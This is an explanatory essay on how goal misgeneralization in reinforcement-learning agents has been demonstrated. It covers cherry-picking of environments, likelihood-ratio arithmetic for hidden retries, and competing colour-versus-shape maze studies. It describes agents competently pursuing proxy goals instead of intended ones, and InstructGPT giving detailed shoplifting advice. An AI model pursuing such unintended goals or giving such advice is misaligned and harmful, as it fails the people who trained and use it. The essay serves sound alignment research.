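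A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco suggested a different wording of the agent's goal, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent went on to open every chest when it wasn't stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory display. An agent that eventually opens every chest earns the full reward, only later than necessary. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step delay reduces a chest's value by only about 5%. Such an agent might have the intended goal but pursue it inefficiently. The case for a different goal is much stronger if the agent leaves chests unopened while it chases useless keys.

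Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game so that less depends on wording. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so the scores are easier to compare. The researchers treat the proxy goal as a separate reward function and use it to decide which levels can distinguish it from the intended goal, so they had to specify it before building the training set.

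They then tested agents from standard training. The agents were competent on the usual kind of training level, but on the test levels they scored high by the proxy and low by the intended goal. An agent that collected all the keys and then opened all the chests would, with enough time, score high on both, so these scores are evidence against the commenter's wording for these agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the share of separating levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In Keys and Chests, the failure persisted until the share reached about one in ten, so it didn't depend on a single convenient setting.

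The published description of the agent's goal in Monster Gridworld is also loose. Shah and colleagues list the unintended goal as "collect apples and shields", without saying how many apples a shield is worth to the agent. They explain that the possible goals range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters, and that the agent's behaviour fell somewhere in the middle. Their explanation is a fair account of the results, but almost any mixture of apples and shields would fit the short description.

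### When to stop and what to show

Shah says the team adjusted Monster Gridworld "quite a bit" before they got relatively clean results. They adjusted Tree Gridworld less once they had simplified it, and the expressions task hardly at all. Each time, they stopped when the example worked. This is a natural way to build a demonstration, but an environment that produces the expected failure immediately gets less scrutiny than one that doesn't.

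The paper sets out three criteria for an example. The model must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, it must visibly keep its capabilities, and it must be possible to attribute a goal to it. The third criterion requires some non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible.

One unpublished experiment failed the third criterion. The team suspected that a language model that summarised news articles might learn that stating real-world facts was important, and would then invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. Shah recalled that the model did sometimes make up facts, but that the overall impression was "it does weird stuff" rather than that it was competently pursuing a goal. The team left the experiment out, along with many other attempts that were not good enough.

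Leaving it out was correct under their definition, since confused behaviour isn't goal misgeneralization. But because the team selected the remaining examples for coherence, readers cannot use them to estimate how often a model fails coherently rather than confusedly. Selecting for coherence also favours goals that people can describe in a short phrase. If a model pursued something orderly but hard to describe, researchers might well have classed it as weird behaviour.

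Public collections of examples have the same limitation. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) invited readers to add cases of goal misgeneralization to a shared spreadsheet. Such a list is useful for studying what the failures have in common, but it excludes experiments in which the agent generalized as intended.

Shah and colleagues disclosed how they selected their videos. On the project's website, they label the CoinRun and Monster Gridworld videos "cherry-picked" and link to randomly selected ones beside them. For the agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres, the main videos were themselves selected at random. The paper likewise shows one randomly picked run of Tree Gridworld and reports that runs with other seeds showed the same pattern. Readers can use the random videos to check whether the cherry-picked ones are typical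 of the finished environment, but not whether they are typical of the versions that the team abandoned.

### Examples that nobody set out to build

Shah said that two examples involved no coaxing. One is the partner-following agent, from an experiment called Cultural Transmission. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) had already reported the problem, listing among its limitations that the agent "happily follows an incorrect demonstration". The researchers had built the agent to learn from others, so nobody had adjusted its training to produce this failure.

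In training, the partner sometimes dropped out partway through an episode. Shah and colleagues chose to remove this feature when they tested the agent, and to add one partner that moved at random and another that always went to a wrong sphere next. With the partner that was always wrong, the agent did far worse than a random policy over 100 random seeds. This partner is an extreme case that makes the failure look as bad as possible. It also separates the two possible goals well, because following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order then require different routes throughout.

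The other example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. The original paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the prompt as "cherry-picked" to show how the model follows instructions on potentially harmful prompts, and the answers as random samples. So although Shah's team did not coax the model into failing, someone had already selected the question.

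Shah and colleagues call InstructGPT only a "possible example", for a different reason. During training, the people who rated answers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. If they did, the model was doing what its training rewarded. No choice of test prompt can resolve this doubt, because it concerns the intended goal rather than the model's behaviour.

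### Tuning for competence and tuning for fit

These adjustments can be defended on the grounds that the examples only have to show that goal misgeneralization can happen. This defence holds for Monster Gridworld. Agents trained on short episodes and agents trained on longer ones faced the same fast monsters in the test, but only those trained on short episodes kept collecting extra shields after the monsters were gone. The monsters' speed may have helped create the preference for shields in training, but it cannot by itself explain the difference between the two groups.

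The defence is weaker for Keys and Chests as Langosco and colleagues first described it, because a loose description can make an inefficient agent look like one with an unintended goal. Retraining agents in a revised environment produces new behaviour that could contradict the hypothesis, but revising the description does not, so the revised wording needs a further test.

It also matters why researchers change an environment. Some changes are needed before an agent can act competently. If agents wander because the grid is too crowded, their behaviour is little evidence of any goal, and spacing out the objects helps test every hypothesis equally. Researchers make other changes because agents behave competently but not as expected. Making the monsters faster seems to be one of these, since the agents had been running away, which is a sensible way to avoid losing points. The change removed that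 option and made shields more useful.

That change was legitimate, because the team wanted to study what happens when an agent comes to depend on shields. But the abandoned version is also evidence about how easily this proxy goal arises, because it suggests that agents in a very similar game needn't acquire a strong interest in shields. Removing the shields from Tree Gridworld combined both kinds of change. The team did it because the agent wasn't learning, but removing them also replaced the proxy goal the team had planned to demonstrate with another one.

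A reader can tell the two kinds of change apart if the researchers report what the agent did before each change and how well it scored on a measure independent of the suspected goal, such as training reward. A low score before the change points to a competence problem, while a good score together with unexpected behaviour points to tuning for fit. The appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the monsters' 20% chance of a double move and notes that it effectively makes them faster than the agent. Shah gave the reason for this choice in a reply to Kaufmann, but could only guess at the reason for the density of the objects.

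## How choosing among variants weakens the evidence

Elementary probability shows roughly how much evidence is lost when readers see only the variants in which the agent did what the researchers expected. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative, except those measured in a named study.

### What one fit is worth

A fit is a result that matches the predictions of a stated goal. How strongly it supports that goal depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reported result if the agent has the goal divided by its probability if the agent does not. For a single run, the denominator is the false-fit rate, *a*, the probability that an agent without the goal still produces a fit.

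Suppose an agent with the goal produces a fit 90% of the time and an agent without it 20% of the time. A researcher fixes one variant in advance, runs it once and gets a fit. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If someone gave the goal a 20% chance beforehand, their prior odds were 0.25. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.125, or a probability of about 53%.

### One fit from several tries

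Now suppose that the researcher tries up to ten variants and reports only one that gave a fit. All the reader learns is that at least one of the ten did so, and that is the event whose probability matters. An agent without the goal misses in any one variant with probability 1 − *a*. If the variants are independent, it misses in all *k* of them with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false fit is

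1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

With *a* = 0.2 and ten variants, this comes to 0.89. An agent with the goal is almost certain to fit at least once in ten tries, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.89, or 1.12. The reported fit raises a 20% prior to about 22%.

| Variants tried (illustrative) | Chance of at least one false fit | Likelihood ratio of the reported fit | Probability of the goal, starting from 20% |
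|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.75 | 41% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 27% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 22% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 20% |

Most of the damage comes early. A single hidden retry removes more of the evidence than the next three together.

The same formula applies in significance testing. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, describe an investigator who runs 20 independent tests and reports only the smallest p-value, which is about 0.05. If all 20 differences are due to chance, the probability of getting at least one p-value that small is about 0.64. They add that this test alone gives no good reason to believe the reported effect, though there may be others.

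Researchers can choose among candidate goals as well as variants. With five goals and five variants, there are 25 chances for a goal to fit. Even if the false-fit rate is 0.05, an agent that has none of the five goals will produce at least one false fit 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72% of the time. If researchers fix one goal in advance, the figure over the same five variants is 23%.

Nobody can apply the formula to a real example such as Monster Gridworld, because Rohin Shah recalled only that the team had adjusted it "quite a bit". Knowing the number of versions would not be enough either, because in some abandoned versions the agents had not learned to act competently, and those versions don't count as misses.

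### Variants that resemble one another

The formula assumes independent variants, but variants of one game are usually related. If ten mazes differ only in wall colour, and the agent doesn't respond to wall colour, all ten give the same result. The chance of at least one false fit stays at 20% and the likelihood ratio stays at 4.5, so hiding nine of the runs doesn't weaken the evidence. But reporting all ten fits also provides no more evidence than reporting one.

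If the variants' outcomes are partly correlated, hidden retries are less misleading and long lists of successes are weaker evidence than if the outcomes were independent, though both effects are milder than under full correlation. Suppose there is an even chance that all the variants share one outcome and an even chance that they are independent. One fit selected from ten hidden tries then has a ratio of about 1.7, compared with 1.12 under independence. Three fits in three variants, all reported, have a ratio of about 7.8, compared with 91 under independence.

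Variants can also be related in a way that makes a false fit more likely. For example, an agent in a five-room maze might always go to the same room, regardless of what is in it. If a researcher who doesn't know this builds five variants with the cheese in a different room each time, the agent will find the cheese in exactly one of them, so a false fit is certain. With five independent variants, each with a 20% chance of a false fit, the chance of at least one would be 67%.

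Candidate goals also overlap. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" fit most of the same CoinRun runs, so 25 combinations of goal and variant usually give fewer than 25 separate chances of a false fit. The true chance of at least one false fit will therefore often be below 72%.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rest on the same unproven account of what drives the system's behaviour, they may all be wrong together, and anyone who treats them as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Tests of a single trained agent share its training seed, its training levels and usually the scoring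 code, so a hundred fits from that agent are weak evidence about agents from other seeds.

### Hidden results and stopping rules

Trying several variants is not a problem if the researcher reports every result. Suppose the researcher gets two misses and then a fit, and reports all three. If the variants are independent, an agent with the goal produces this sequence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and an agent without it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which lowers a 20% prior to less than 2%. If the researcher had hidden the two misses, a trusting reader would have gone from 20% to 53%.

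The ratio is the same whether the researcher planned to test exactly three variants or to continue until the first fit, because the probability of miss, miss, fit is the product of the same three numbers under both plans. The plan doesn't affect the ratio as long as the decision to stop depended only on results that the researcher reports. If the decision depended on unreported runs, the problem of hidden results returns.

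Many statisticians accept this reasoning as a general rule called the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, rejects this principle and holds that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Judging whether a test meets that standard requires knowing what else the procedure could have produced, including when it would have stopped. In the standard example, a researcher takes measurements whose true average is zero and keeps going until their average looks significantly different from zero, which is certain to happen eventually. Mayo concludes that someone who ignores the stopping rule can always find strong evidence for an effect that does not exist.

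That conclusion depends on what the researcher compares. One of Mayo's calculations compares "the average is zero" with whichever average best fits the data, so the alternative hypothesis changes with the results. When both hypotheses make fixed predictions, a researcher cannot guarantee strong evidence by testing more variants. For an agent without the goal, the likelihood ratio in favor of the goal averages exactly 1 after any number of variants, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

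For tests of goals, an open-ended search does little harm if the researcher states the goal and its rival beforehand and reports every run. It does harm if the wording of the goal changes along the way, or if the report is only "we found a fit", since a researcher who keeps trying independent variants will eventually find a fit with almost any agent. It is less clear how much a severity calculation should deduct for early stopping. Corey Yanofsky, a data scientist, complains in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) that Mayo insists on a correction without working out its consequences.

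### Goals worded after the run

Even with a single variant and a single run, a researcher can inflate the evidence by choosing the goal after seeing where the agent goes. In the earlier maze with five rooms, suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent seeks a particular room, with each room equally likely to be its goal, and an 80% chance that it wanders and is equally likely to end up in any of them. An agent that seeks a room reaches it 90% of the time and ends up in each of the other four 2.5% of the time. The agent goes to the third room.

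The researcher now writes that the agent's goal is the third room and correctly notes that this result is 4.5 times as probable for an agent with that goal as for a wanderer. But before the run, the third room had only a 4% chance of being the goal, and the run raises that to 18%, not 53%. The probability that the agent seeks any room at all stays at 20%, because the agent would have ended up in one of the rooms whether or not it was seeking one. Mayo and Cox compare this kind of inference to testing a sharpshooter by letting him fire first and then drawing the bull's-eye around his shots.

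Philosophers have long argued over whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating one its author already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and the extra support comes from that reason. In CoinRun, for example, the coin lay at the far right of every training level, which was a good reason to suspect the goal "move right" before anyone watched the agent in a new level. That goal deserves a higher prior than one chosen from a long list of equally plausible goals, even if a researcher first wrote it down after the test.

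A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why prediction seems to matter. One person sees 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person announces all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because such a run of correct predictions suggests a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now the person who has merely seen them is almost as believable, since the pattern gives a reason to expect the next result. Similarly, a goal such as "the agent goes right", which covers many varied levels in a few words, gives some reason to expect what the agent will do in the next level, even if someone proposed it after seeing the results, whereas a list of what the agent did in each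 level does not.

*How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) argues that how well a hypothesis has been tested depends on how often the procedure would produce a false hypothesis, not on how often it would produce one that fits the data. Someone who measures a desk with a tape measure and concludes from the reading that it is 150 cm long has made a claim that is certain to fit that reading. The claim is still well tested, because a careful person with a tape measure rarely gets a length wrong. Mayo contrasts this with trying again and again until a result looks impressive, which often produces false claims.

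The same runs that suggest an agent's goal can also support it well. Suppose a researcher starts an agent at random squares in 100 varied mazes and names a square as its goal only if at least 90 runs end there. A wandering agent would almost never pass this test, so a square named in this way has good support. By contrast, a researcher who adds an exception to the goal after every surprising run will always end up with a description that fits, whatever the agent is like. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a hypothesis to known data is a fault only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting, which means matching accidents of the data in a way that makes future predictions worse.

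According to John Worrall, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, when scientists use data to fill in a number that a theory leaves open, the data support the completed theory only if the theory itself has independent support. For example, scientists can calculate the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp using the pattern of fringes it makes, but only by assuming that light is a wave. Likewise, if an agent seeks some fixed place, one run can be good evidence of which place it seeks, but that run is poor evidence that the agent seeks a place rather than an object, or that it seeks anything at all.

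### Failed searches for counterexamples

Searching for a misfit and failing to find one can strengthen the evidence for a description of an agent's goal. Suppose a researcher believes that an agent's goal is to go right and builds ten different variants intended to make it do something else. Each variant would expose a wrong description 30% of the time, while an agent that really has the goal would pass each one 98% of the time. If the agent passes all ten, the probability of that result is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82 if the description is right and 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 29, which raises a 20% prior to about 88%. A single pass would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

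The result depends on how likely each variant is to expose a wrong description. If each had only a 5% chance of doing so, ten passes would together give a ratio of about 1.4. This matches Mayo and Cox's principle that a test provides evidence that a flaw is absent only if it would probably have revealed the flaw had there been one. The researcher also has to report every attempt, because leaving out the one variant in which the agent turned left would again mean selecting only the results that fit the description.

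Mayo and Cox give a second reason why a long search may help. Police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database until they find a match. If the test is accurate, the people who didn't match make the eventual match more convincing, because each rules out a possible culprit. They contrast this with the investigator who runs 20 tests, whose failures make the one success less convincing. The difference is that the police already know someone left the DNA, whereas the investigator doesn't know whether any of the 20 effects is real.

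Tests of goals can resemble either case. If it is clear that an agent competently pursues one of a short list of goals, ruling out most of the list makes the remaining goals more likely. If it is not clear that the agent pursues any goal, or if the list may omit the true one, a search through many candidates looks more like the 20 tests. Researchers who want to eliminate rival goals should therefore first establish that the agent competently pursues one of the goals on their list.

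### Measuring the false-fit rate in CoinRun

All these calculations need a false-fit rate, and a guess such as 20% may be badly wrong. In CoinRun, the crude script that Armstrong and colleagues tested collected a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels. If collecting the coin counts as a fit with "the agent wants the coin", one collected coin favors that hypothesis over a policy like the script by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.555 ≈ 1.8, even if a true coin-seeker would always collect it.

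A missed coin is more informative than a collected one. Suppose, again for illustration, that a competent coin-seeker would get the coin in 95% of levels. One collected coin then favours coin-seeking over the script by 1.7 to 1, while one missed coin favours the script by 8.9 to 1. Calculating these ratios requires measuring the script's success rate.

Langosco and colleagues made the opposite claim, that their agent ignored the coin. Their baseline was a policy that could not see the coin. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Even the blind policy would not do this every time, since it would sometimes run into the coin.

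Their trained agent misgeneralized less often than the blind policy, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level. Their description of the agent, that it "generally ignores the coin completely", is therefore too strong. But the comparison assumes that the agent and the blind policy survive equally well, because a character that dies before the end of a level cannot count as misgeneralizing.

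The baseline changes the identity claim but not the existence claim, since an agent that wanted the coin and was good at getting it would have missed it far less often. If a paper had reported only how many coins the agent ran past, without the figure for a blind policy, readers could not have told complete indifference from a slight attraction.

A false-fit rate also applies only to the rival it was measured for. In Mayo's example, one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the likelihood ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" over that rival is infinite. Yet the sighting barely tests the 90% figure, because many other percentages would also have made a white swan likely. Likewise, the permeable-wall test in CoinRun very strongly favoured "go right" over "go to the end wall", but did not favour it over a habit of pressing the right-hand key.

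### Averaging over possible goals

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues contains a way of correcting for a goal that someone chose afterwards. It builds on Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who compare two explanations of a path τ, an agent pursuing a goal and a device following a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability of the path under each explanation:

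*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*_dev(τ | *d*) η_dev(*d*)

Here *R* is a possible reward function and *d* a possible device. The weights η are priors, the plausibility assigned to each goal or device before anyone saw the path, and each set of weights sums to 1. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. Given that the system is an agent, the probability of a particular goal is proportional to *p*_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*).

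Averaging over all the candidate goals keeps the best-fitting one from overstating the evidence. In the maze with five rooms, the run has probability 0.9 if the agent was seeking the third room and 0.025 if it was seeking any one of the others. The average is (0.9 + 4 × 0.025)/5 = 0.2, the same as for a wandering agent, so the run was no evidence that the agent sought any room. With *N* equally weighted goals, the best-fitting one contributes only 1/*N* of its likelihood to the average, so its contribution shrinks as the list from which a researcher could have picked gets longer.

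In their 20 × 20 grid, Langosco and colleagues gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal and added the actual goal to the list. Their devices reacted only to the type of cell in front of them and to their own last move. The researchers scripted four types of path, and the table below shows the results. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean that the explanation makes the path more probable.

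| Scripted path | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

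Choosing among at most 401 candidate goals can add no more than about 6 to the agent's score, if the logarithms are natural, so the deduction for that choice is modest in this grid. The route to the old position still favours an agent by 15.9 after the deduction, or about 8 million to 1. The evidence from a few purposeful steps can therefore outweigh the deduction for a long list of possible goals, provided the goals are as simple as "reach this square".

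However, these were scripted paths, and Langosco and colleagues did not do this calculation for their trained agents in CoinRun or the mazes. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The averages also don't correct for unreported runs, so a researcher who leaves out the paths that wander will get a high probability of agency from the rest.

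The choice of prior can reverse the result. Orseau and colleagues used a small grid in which the only possible goals were four coloured balloons. A system that turned whenever it faced a wall was clearly classified as a device. They note that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", but that explanation was unavailable because avoiding walls was not one of the possible goals.

In another of their examples, the system heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. The device explanation scores 64.5 and an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.1, where lower is better, so that prior favors the device explanation. If the prior also allows agents that occasionally change goals, the agent explanation scores 30.3, and the same path becomes overwhelming evidence of an agent. The broader prior is reasonable because people do change their minds. But a researcher who decides whether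 to allow changes of goal after seeing the path regains some of the freedom that averaging was supposed to remove.

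## Colour or shape: three studies of what a maze agent pursues

An agent that has learned to find a yellow line in a maze may be seeking yellow things, line-shaped things or only things that are both. Three groups of researchers have studied this kind of question. The first concluded that colour mattered more than shape. The second found that the answer depended on the colour of one test object and the training seed. The third found that shape usually mattered more.

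### A yellow gem against a red line

Langosco and colleagues suspected that their CoinRun agent had learned "move right" because that rule is simple to carry out, so they designed a maze experiment in which no such rule would work. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line at a random spot. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, also at random spots. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which one object blocked the way to the other. Langosco and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for colour over shape.

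An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), describes the objects differently. It reports that the agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always reached the star, except when it got stuck in a corner. In both versions, the agent chooses between yellow and red, so neither shows what it would do with other colours.

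The 102 episodes are enough to establish that the agent usually went to the gem, with a true rate between about 82% and 94%. It is harder to say what the agent was responding to.

### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to reproduce the result with the original code. They noticed that the program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 × 25 squares, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

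Suppose an agent with no preference between the objects goes to whichever one it can see, and is equally likely to reach either first if it sees both or neither. It will then reach the gem first in 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 65% of episodes, rather than 50%, whether or not the two objects tend to disappear in the same levels. The observed 89% is well above 65%, so the agent probably did favour the gem, but by less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

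Shrinking the images also removed most of the information about shape. In the largest mazes, an object that remained visible covered between one and four pixels, and at that size a line looks much like a gem. The colours had smaller flaws too, as the red line had a few yellow pixels and the gem's yellow differed slightly from the line's.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze to remove these problems. It always had 5 × 5 squares and no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other, and the researchers did not need to exclude any episodes. They redrew the objects in pure colours and ended each test episode when the agent reached either one. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

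They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference. They recorded the length of each episode to check the agents' competence. A trained agent took about four steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

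The first agent trained in the simpler maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Poor visibility therefore can't fully explain that preference.

### Replacing the red line with a green one

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. By the reasoning of the original experiment, the agents that preferred the line now favoured shape over colour. With a blue line, some agents became much worse at reaching either object.

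Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores an image. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. During training, an agent could therefore find the yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and the reward did not favour any of these options.

In a maze with a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green grid. An agent that relies on that grid and has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem therefore sees only the gem and goes to it. A green line looks exactly like the training object in that grid, so the same agent may well choose it over a yellow gem. A researcher would say that this agent pursues colour after running only the first test, but shape after running only the second.

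The original mazes had textured backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines in them were not mirror images. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures caused this, because their colours are unevenly spread across the three grids. When they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the two sets of results were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

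If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. The researchers discuss only the most interesting of the 14 tests they gave these agents, but they report the results of all 14.

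Another experiment counts against the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the object appears only in the red grid. They expected this to prevent goal misgeneralization. In the red grid, a yellow line is identical to the training object, so an agent choosing between a yellow line and a red gem should take the line. About half the agents pursued the gem instead, and the researchers say they do not know why. These agents may have responded to the green in the yellow line. If so, colour affected their choice in a way the explanation doesn't cover.

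The paper's abstract attributes the behaviour to agents detecting the object through a particular colour channel. The conclusion attributes only part of the behaviour to how images encode colour, and the evidence fits this weaker claim better.

### Unusual agents among 512

The largest group in the study was 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Again, the agents differed only in their seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair. They then searched the resulting 22 figures per agent for unusual cases, using several outlier-detection tools and simple sorting.

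One of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure colour. The researchers say such outliers occur "on a scale of 1 in 500".

Sampling error cannot explain a strong preference measured over 1,000 levels, because the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. How often such agents arise is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also decided what counted as unusual after looking at the figures, and in a search that wide, some agent is bound to look strange in some respect. They acknowledge this for an agent with slightly circular preferences among coloured lines, calling the pattern "almost surely just a statistical artefact". To estimate how often a particular oddity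 occurs, they would have to define it first and then train a new group of agents.

### Testing every pair

Brown and Young varied the training goal much more widely. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 12 learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross or a blue ring. The other 96 learned to reach one object and then learned to reach a second. Each agent saw an 8 × 8 maze as an image of 128 × 128 pixels, so every object was drawn in a square of 16 × 16 pixels and could not disappear.

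Since they tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, they could ask whether its choices formed a consistent ranking. They used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score *V* for a given agent, and the predicted probability that the agent reaches *A* rather than *B* is

1/(1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of these held-out comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The result covers nearly 300 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and excludes pairs in which the agent's preference was weaker than 10 percentage points. Agents that had seen only one object at a time in training had no reason to rank pairs of objects consistently, so this is good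 evidence that their choices in new mazes were not arbitrary.

On average, the agents' preferences followed the shape of the training object more than its colour, but individual agents differed greatly. The agent that learned to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent that learned to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

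Brown and Young also fitted a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history and estimates how strongly each feature affects generalization. The estimate is 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for both rings and pluses. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, has the lowest estimate of any colour, at 1.6, but blue (4.8) and red (4.5) both have higher estimates than diamonds (3.5). A researcher who chose a red diamond as the training object could therefore honestly report that colour matters more than shape, and one who chose a red cross could report the opposite.

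The order of training also mattered. When an agent trained to reach a red diamond was then trained to reach a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It had already learned to go to red objects, so it may have had little need to learn the new shape.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
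|---|---|---|---|
| Training object | Yellow line | Yellow, white or red line | 12 combinations of colour and shape, singly or in sequence |
| Agents | Several seeds | Over 1,000, in groups of 100 or 512 that differ only in seed | 108 in the main analysis, one seed per training history |
| Test | Yellow gem against red line | Up to 14 tests per agent, with various colours and shapes | All 276 pairs of 24 objects |
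| Maze and image | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, 64 × 64 pixels | 5 × 5 squares, 64 × 64 pixels | 8 × 8 squares, 128 × 128 pixels |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per object |
| Main result | Colour over shape | Depends on the line's colour and the seed | Usually shape over colour |

The studies differ in training, network and rendering as well as in their tests, so the choice of tests alone may not explain their different answers. Brown and Young used a simpler network than the other two teams, penalised the agent slightly for each step and gave it much clearer images of the objects. Their red, green and blue objects each used a single colour channel, and they had no yellow ones, so the ambiguity that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in the yellow line could not arise in the same form. Any of these differences might have made shape more important. To find out how much the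 choice of tests contributed, researchers would have to give the same agents both sets of tests.

The effect of the test is much clearer within the study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek. The same 100 trained agents faced a red line and then a green one, and many switched from the gem to the line. Only the line's colour had changed between the tests, so that change must have caused the switch.

Studies of image classifiers disagree in a similar way. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three types of network on simple images in which colour and shape predicted the correct label equally well. All three relied almost entirely on colour. By contrast, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on photographs grouped new objects by shape more than by colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek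 cite the first study as a reason to expect a preference for colour, and Brown and Young cite the second as agreeing with their own result. Neither study settles whether a maze agent should prefer colour or shape, because the classifiers learned from very different images.

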